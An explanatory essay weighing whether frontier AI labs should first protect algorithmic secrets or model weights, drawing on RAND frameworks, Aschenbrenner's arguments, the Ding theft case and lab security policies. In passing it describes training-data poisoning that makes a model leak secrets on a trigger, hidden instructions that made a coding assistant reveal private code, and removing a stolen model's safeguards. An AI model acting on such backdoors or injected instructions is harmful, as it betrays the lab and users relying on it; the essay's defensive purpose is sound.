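# Should AI Labs Protect Algorithmic Secrets or Model Weights First?

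## What weights and algorithmic secrets are, and how each can be lost

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Rival companies, criminal groups and foreign states might want to steal their model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Protecting either one costs money and slows research, so a lab has to decide which to protect first and how far to go. Some people would start with the secrets, some would start with the weights, and others doubt that a lab can keep either secure for long.

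### Model weights

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A developer trains the network by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce its mistakes. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the largest models have trillions of weights (the word "parameters" means nearly the same thing). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes two stages of training. Pre-training runs huge amounts of text, images and sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance with smaller datasets and rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,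 and the result is a very long list of weights.

The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3*, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card gives a four-bit storage format, or half a byte per parameter, so the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Copying a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, so a defender can at least watch for the transfer.

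A lab cannot keep a model's weights locked away, because running the model (called inference) requires loading them into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, and customers expect answers at any hour. Customers usually get those answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the earlier of two AI security frameworks from the US research organisation RAND, lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public API, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs the model itself. A single setting can also hold many copies. The chip maker AMD (2026) fitted one working instance of Kimi K3 onto eight of its processors, and a service with millions of users needs many such groups of chips, each with its own copy of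 the weights.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs chips and the model's architecture. The architecture is the layout of the network before training, and an expert may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights file. Renting chips to run a model costs little compared with training it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented Nvidia chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. A thief would have a harder time, because Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, publishes the architecture and the software to run the model was already available. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, acknowledged in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the weights do not always reveal the full architecture. He called such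 obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

Theft also removes the lab's safeguards. A lab can monitor what customers ask through the API and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who runs a private copy escapes the monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing. The lab cannot recall a copy once it has leaked. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. It cited press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

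A rival can get a model's abilities without breaking in. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. An ordinary customer account may be enough to attempt it. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Examples include Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. Once a model's weights are public, guarding any particular copy of them is pointless.

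### Algorithmic secrets

No single file holds a lab's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the second of RAND's frameworks, calls these methods "algorithmic insights" and counts both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw data, the weights themselves and public knowledge. Failed experiments matter too, because the scheme used to analyse the paper's expert workshop includes the value of knowing what does not work. The paper sorts insights into three kinds, according to the stage of a model's life at which the method is used. The examples below are all public now, since nobody outside a lab can describe methods that are still secret.

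Training insights improve a model before or during training. They include network designs, ways of cleaning data, and rules for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. The standard example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still use. Its central mechanism, attention, weighs how much each part of the input matters to the meaning of the part the model is processing.

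Post-training insights improve the abilities of an existing model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains the model on good sample answers. People then compare different answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had stolen this method before publication would have gained no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

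Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. For example, a large model normally writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, which is slow. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. Users get their text sooner, and the lab can serve more users with the same chips.

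A thief needs quite different resources to use algorithmic secrets than to use weights. A training recipe is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though they might sell it to someone who has them. A well-equipped rival can benefit from the same recipe across several generations of models.

### What makes a secret easy or hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how easily a secret gets out: its size, how many people have access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it.

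Algorithmic secrets can be far smaller than weights. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that changes how each step of training updates the weights. It reports a gain of more than 30 percent in sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns as much from fewer examples. The core routine is about a dozen lines of code, perhaps 500 bytes, so a one-terabyte weight file is some two billion times larger. Muon was published openly, and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, now includes it, with Moonshot's variant as an option, which shows how easily a compact method can spread. An even smaller example, from RAND's list of published insights, is the prompting trick of adding "let's think step by step" to a question. Other secrets are harder to take, since a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to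 memorize.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who have access. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a lab that lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is only illustrative, but the same calculation applies to anything a group of people can copy. A lab can reduce the number of people with access to the weights, because most people who use a model need only its answers. Methods are harder to confine because staff need to know them to do their work. For example, RAND observed in 2024 that researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model efficient both have to know the architecture.

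A lab can confine its weights to servers, but a training recipe may exist at once in code, an internal document, slides for management and the memory of the people who devised it. Each of these can be stolen in a different way. A hacker can copy the code, a visitor can photograph the slides, and a friendly stranger at a conference can get the inventor to explain the idea.

Outsiders can also work out some methods from what a lab releases. When a lab first sells a model that visibly reasons through a problem before answering, every competitor learns that the approach works. Outputs, response times and published test results can reveal parts of an architecture, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace that an outsider could find. The two assets overlap because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them.

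The value of an algorithmic secret depends on whether the method carries over to other models and hardware, and on how long rivals take to find it or something better, which may be weeks or years. There is little sign that more valuable secrets are easier to defend. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through one overheard phone call.

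### Grades of attacker and levels of defence

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), which measures the resources behind a single operation. The figures below are upper bounds for each grade.

| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
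| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

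The gap between OC3 and OC4 is wider than the difference in budget implies. A state operation has legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and infrastructure that no criminal group can buy. OC3 covers two very different threats, outside gangs and the lab's own employees. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars but already has a badge and a password, and RAND judged that robust defence against either threat takes a comparable investment.

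Five security levels (SL) mirror the five grades. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, but not insiders. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 to most standard operations by leading states. For SL5, RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the defences would stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. The attacks that SL4 would miss also matter, because the top states can mount more than a hundred operations of that grade in a year and can try again after a failure. The levels are based on expert judgement, which for the 2024 report came mainly from interviews with 32 specialists, rather than on measured break-in rates.

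The 2026 framework applies the scale separately to the two assets, as weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A lab may aim for a different level for each; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets. The reverse is harder, because each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level and adds more. A lab that wants ISL4 therefore has to implement most of WSL4 too.

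### Why a lab has to choose

Labs cannot protect everything to the highest level because they are racing each other, and the money, staff time and disruption involved rise steeply with the capability of the attacker. They must spend money on guarded data centres, dedicated hardware and, near the top of the scale, shielded buildings. Security engineers are scarce, and they cannot harden the servers that hold the weights and review every researcher's laptop in the same week. Security can also disrupt research. Up to level 2, the measures are ordinary good practice and staff barely notice them. At level 3 they start to get in the way, and at levels 4 and 5 they change how the whole organisation works.

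Protecting weights slows research mostly by restricting who can access certain machines, while protecting algorithmic secrets restricts what colleagues may tell each other, and AI research often depends on combining ideas from several teams. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict measures are a burden and that strong security needs them, but disagreed over whether the secrets are worth that burden. Secure facilities and staff vetting can take years to set up, so a lab has to judge this long before it knows how valuable its next model or method will be.

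## The case for protecting algorithmic secrets first

The fullest argument for protecting algorithmic secrets first is still the security essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading. Aschenbrenner published the series in June 2024, two months after he left OpenAI. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive by about 2027.

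Aschenbrenner wants labs to protect both algorithmic secrets and model weights against foreign intelligence services, especially China's. He wants work on both to start immediately, because the special hardware and data centres needed to secure the weights take years to design. But he thinks the secrets need the highest level of protection "years before" the weights do.

His reason is that models age quickly. A thief who took GPT-4 in 2024 would have had a model that OpenAI was about to surpass, without the methods for building the next one. He thought weights would become critical later, once a model was powerful enough, and he worried most about a model that could do AI research by itself. But he thought the labs were already inventing the methods behind that later model. He expected them to run short of fresh text to train on, at which point extra chips alone would stop helping. They would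 get past this "data wall" with new techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and training on data that models write themselves. A rival could use stolen techniques in every later training run, but would be stuck without them, however many chips it had.

He argued that algorithmic secrets had mattered less before because labs used to publish almost everything, which was also why open-weight models were fairly good in 2024. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, so he expected American labs to pull years ahead if they kept their methods secret.

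Aschenbrenner did not think they were doing so. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that staff stored material on easily hacked online services and talked at parties in San Francisco. He predicted that key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest.

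### Can anyone keep such secrets?

Aschenbrenner argues that companies can keep valuable ideas secret, and cites quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. Several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep that advantage for years. He adds that perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need the working details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. A lab could vet and monitor a group of that size. The trading example is anecdotal, and trading firms never had a tradition of publishing their work, but it does show that a company can keep an idea secret even when it takes only an hour to explain.

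Aschenbrenner also uses an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner regards as the mistake that doomed it. Keeping one result secret made a great difference, but only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong.

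Others object that secrecy would slow American labs down so much that they would lose their lead anyway. Aschenbrenner replies that this confuses the interest of one lab with the interest of the country. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown by itself may fall behind its competitors. If every lab accepts it, the country's lead still grows at 90 percent of the old speed, which is better than having thieves erase it as fast as it grows. The argument depends on the size of the slowdown, and the 10 percent figure is his illustration, not a measurement.

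### What a lead in methods is worth

Aschenbrenner measures the value of algorithmic secrets in computing power. He estimates that better methods make training about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) more efficient each year, so a lab with a two-year lead in methods can match its rival's results with a tenth of the computing power. He guesses that US export controls on advanced chips make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. He concludes that the United States accepts large costs to impose this threefold handicap while leaking methods worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power.

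Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a similar rate in their 2026 RAND study. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a lead of *t* months is worth a factor of 2^(*t*/8) in computing:

| Lead in methods | At Aschenbrenner's rate | At a halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8x | 1.7x |
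| 12 months | 3.2x | 2.8x |
| 24 months | 10x | 8x |
| 48 months | 100x | 64x |

The two rates nearly agree, so the argument depends on the length of the lead. Secrets are worth more than a threefold disadvantage in chips only if the lead exceeds about a year (11 months at Aschenbrenner's rate, 13 at RAND's). A six-month lead is worth less than the export controls. The formula also assumes that the theft closes the whole gap and that the rival would otherwise have stayed the same distance behind.

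It is unclear whether a thief with fewer chips would get the full benefit. The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to the results of many published systems and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small language models, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much more computing the older version needed to match the newer one. All the changes it tested came to less than 10 times combined. The total was still under 100 times after adding estimates from other research for the improvements it could not test.

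Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. The clearest case is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one step at a time. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and the gap kept growing with the computing budget. The second is a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the methods they examined give a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At a budget about a million times smaller, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. They conclude that developers with more computing have benefited more from new methods than smaller developers have.

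This weakens the case for secrecy much more for thieves with little computing power than for those with a lot. Between the small budget and the large one, computing grows by a factor of about a million and the gain by a factor of about 170. If that growth is spread evenly, the gain rises by a factor of 2.3 for every tenfold increase in computing. A criminal group or a small company would get little from a method that helps most in giant training runs. For a national champion with a tenth of the leader's chips, which is the thief Aschenbrenner has in mind, the gain from eleven years of progress would be smaller by a factor of only about 2.

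The finding is open to dispute. Ho and colleagues also checked whether methods had changed how fast performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly, but their largest model had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Their study also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that Aschenbrenner expected to matter most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because budgets were growing and they needed such methods. If so, a country short of chips might invent good small-scale methods of its own. That possibility would not help a thief much, because a thief can take only the methods that the leading lab developed for its own very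 large training runs.

### RAND's study of how secrets leak

Aschenbrenner described security at the labs from personal experience and rumour. RAND's study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, is more systematic. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for each of the five grades of attacker. Most came from security work, and only one listed AI research as a speciality. They were well placed to judge how a secret might get out, but less so to judge its value or how much a given rule would hinder research.

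The study lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain a method. RAND had already identified 38 of them as threats to weights, and six are new:

- questioning staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger

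Five of the six work because a method can be so small. Its small size also makes some of the older routes more dangerous. A hacked video-conferencing system may capture an entire method in one meeting, but it is at most a first step towards stealing weights.

The experts worried most about human sources. Researchers like to discuss their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees carry what they know to their next job, sometimes without realising that any of it is proprietary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that even amateurs can use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

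A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant with access to a lab's entire codebase may suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code from private repositories.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person or system holds only the part it needs. Each insight security level (ISL) includes everything below it and applies this principle more strictly:

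| Level | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices; private copies of models for internal tests | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the work; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for leavers | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices or removable storage; limits on copying and screen capture | Noticeable friction |
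| ISL4 | Machines cut off from the internet; two-person access; shielded, soundproof rooms; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere; rules on travel, relationships and publications | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Isolated, fortified sites; government-style clearances; no remote work; housing on site; nobody works in two top compartments | Severe, with no exceptions for convenience |

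The last rule in the table is especially burdensome because researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. The experts agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain but disagreed about the highest ones. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money.

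ISL3 is probably the most useful level for judging Aschenbrenner's proposal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it to what defence contractors already do and think labs could start on it now. It is meant to stop insiders and criminal groups, which covers much of the careless leakage Aschenbrenner complained about. It would not stop a determined state, and he thought labs would need the government's help for that.

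### A stolen model and a stolen method

RAND's study supports one part of the case for secrets. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a well-equipped thief can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods, in some respects, "more strategically valuable than any single model". This is essentially Aschenbrenner's point about ageing models, and it has the same limit, because the advantage lasts only until the thief would have found the method, or a better one, independently.

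The study gives much less support for protecting secrets *first*. Since stolen weights can reveal methods, the measures for secrets build on those for weights. In the study's example, a lab aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend that choice. They leave it to each lab to decide what its methods are worth, and consider it an open question whether society is better off when general improvements in AI stay secret or spread.

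A lab cannot sensibly spend on protecting secrets instead of weights, but it can bring forward the measures that protecting weights alone would not require, such as compartmentalized research, exit procedures and rules about what staff may discuss. Many of these need no new buildings or hardware, so they are easier to start early.

### The theft from Google

The best-documented theft of AI know-how from a leading lab was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2026). Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. He told potential investors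 that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Aschenbrenner quotes the indictment, which describes how Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Google has some of the best security in the industry, but it did not immediately detect this simple method. Limits on copying and automatic checks on outgoing data, both of which RAND places at ISL3, are aimed at this kind of theft.

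The judge has since taken a milder view of the case than prosecutors did. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

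Ding is pursuing an appeal (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US government has continued to pursue the people around him, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal of information, and that even a feeble attempt can work for a long time. It is weaker evidence about the secrets Aschenbrenner had in mind, because Ding took details of Google's chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights does not include chips, and none of the material prosecutors described explained how to train a better model.

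### OpenAI's breach and its change of course

A breach at OpenAI came closer to the core methods. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company knows how valuable the details were. Still, the incident fits RAND's picture of weights being better protected than ideas.

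Aschenbrenner had already made his own dispute with OpenAI public in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against foreign theft, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a warning over this, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. The stated reason for the firing was a leak. He had sent outside researchers a document on safety and security, which he said contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI told the Times that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security and said that it had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined.

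OpenAI's public position put weights first. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which it published in May 2024, proposed, among other measures, keeping weights encrypted until they reach an authorised chip, so that a stolen file would be useless. Encrypting weights does not protect the algorithmic ideas that researchers remember.

By 2025 OpenAI was also restricting access to ideas. The Financial Times reported that July that the company had introduced "information tenting", which let staff discuss a project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. OpenAI had used the system while developing o1, its first reasoning model. It had also moved some of its technology onto offline computers, put fingerprint locks on certain rooms and blocked unapproved connections to the internet. Tenting resembles the compartments of ISL3, and the offline computers go some way towards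 ISL4. According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of building that model partly by distillation. Tenting and fingerprint locks cannot prevent distillation, because it needs only the answers a model gives customers.

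## The case for protecting model weights first

RAND's 2024 report on AI security set algorithmic secrets aside and focused on weights, partly because of their value. Weights combine the computing power, data and methods that went into a model. A rival would need all three to build an equal model, but someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture and enough chips to run them. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

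RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than the architecture or the training data. Many people at a lab have to know the architecture, and labs often collect training data from public websites or buy it from brokers. Few people need to read the weights, so a lab can keep them behind an interface that answers requests but offers no way to copy the weights.

The risk of misuse is another reason to protect weights first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. A terrorist group could use such a model but could do little with a training recipe.

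### RAND's attack routes and advice

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or guessing passwords. Others include bribing or blackmailing staff, placing an agent among job applicants, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up the signals that computers leak, and armed break-ins. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

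Experts scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each attack route against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight routes were probably feasible only for states. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs, criminals and the danger from insiders, but disagreed much more about what states can do. Several told RAND that most top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

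RAND advises labs to gather all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and cut the number of people with access. It also recommends that they harden the interfaces to the model, watch for insider threats and hire skilled outsiders to attack their defences. Finally, it recommends confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even from the rest of the machine while a chip processes it.

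These steps would not get a lab to SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach that level, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

### How size helps the defender

A lab can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time it takes to leave depends heavily on the connection:

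| What leaves | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Muon's core routine (about 500 bytes) | 0.004 seconds | 0.000004 seconds |
| A one-terabyte model | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | 144 days | 3.5 hours |

If the connection is slow enough, stealing a large model's weights takes months, which gives a defender time to notice, whereas no usable limit on connection speed would stop the theft of a short algorithmic secret.

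The most detailed plan for using this advantage comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with lab staff and former government officials. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the most capable models and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the outgoing data rate, even if an attacker had taken over the software inside.

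Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. That is realistic for a model that only the lab's researchers use. At about four bytes per token, one megabit a second carries some 30,000 tokens a second, far more than a research team can read. A public service is much harder to protect this way. A million people each receiving 50 tokens a second would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic could take a terabyte in about six days. Thieves can also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse.

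Enclaves would slow research too. Each would have to fit in one building, and any data above the transfer limit would have to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible. They also find security gaps in current chips. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

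The standard covers research, software and weights, but gives weights the innermost protection. AI models would run research experiments outside the enclaves, in the wider network. A lab could also follow fewer of the US government's rules for secure buildings if it wanted to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, and not of algorithmic secrets.

### Stealing a model that can do research

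The case for protecting weights first gets stronger once a model can do AI research. A thief with enough chips could run many copies of the model to rediscover the lab's methods, so stealing the weights would eventually yield the secrets too. Aschenbrenner feared this kind of theft most, so on his own timeline, protecting weights becomes a higher priority as AI takes over research.

How much the thief gains depends on how far the stolen model speeds up research. Suppose that the lab's methods are six or twelve months ahead, that the thief would otherwise need the same time to catch up with them, and that it has enough computing power for the experiments:

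| Speed-up from the stolen model | Time to redo 6 months of research | Time to redo 12 months of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2x | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10x | 18 days | 5 weeks |

Stealing the methods directly would still save a thief months if the speed-up were 1.5, but only weeks if it were ten. A thief short of chips would do worse in every row, because the copies of the model and the experiments they run would compete for the same computing power.

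Some people who work on security in the effective altruism movement put weights first for this reason. They think a lab needs SL5 for its weights by the time AI makes research ten times as fast, and the same protection for its secrets soon afterwards. They think it must also stop people inside the company from using the model without permission. Their order differs from Aschenbrenner's mainly in the years before AI automates research.

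By late 2026 the labs had not reached a tenfold speed-up, though AI was already doing much of their work. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders have questioned its judgement on a related point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

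In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### How far the labs have got

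Security has not kept pace with these forecasts. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*) that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun work on SL4, she said, and some were well behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies, which do not publish their levels. She also called algorithmic secrets a "much harder payload to secure" than weights, and thought that the strict compartments of US government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much.

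*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a similar picture. Its fictional leading lab is at about SL2 in early 2026 and is working towards SL3. A year earlier, the worst theft would have been of algorithmic secrets, but by 2026 losing the weights is more dangerous because they could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent. Chinese spies steal the weights of a better model in early 2027. The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not independent evidence about real labs, but it shows how the priority could change within two years.

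The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path.

### What Anthropic chose

Anthropic has made protecting weights central to its safety policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Access to the weights is temporary and requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. The company also began limiting outgoing data, hoping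 to eventually set the limits so low that thieves could hardly get the weights out before someone noticed.

These rules, known as ASL-3, cover attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. They do not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by insiders who already have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders generally, so ASL-3 is weaker in that respect. Anthropic mentions its other intellectual property only as part of its wider security programme.

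Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that once AI automates research, every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. This would probably take security close to SL4, one level below the task force's target. Anthropic would treat the automation threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

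Anthropic recommends that standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did.

In its public roadmap, last revised in October 2026, Anthropic aims to finish broadly strengthening its internal systems by July 2027, several months after the earliest date it thinks AI might automate research. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this reduced productivity, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

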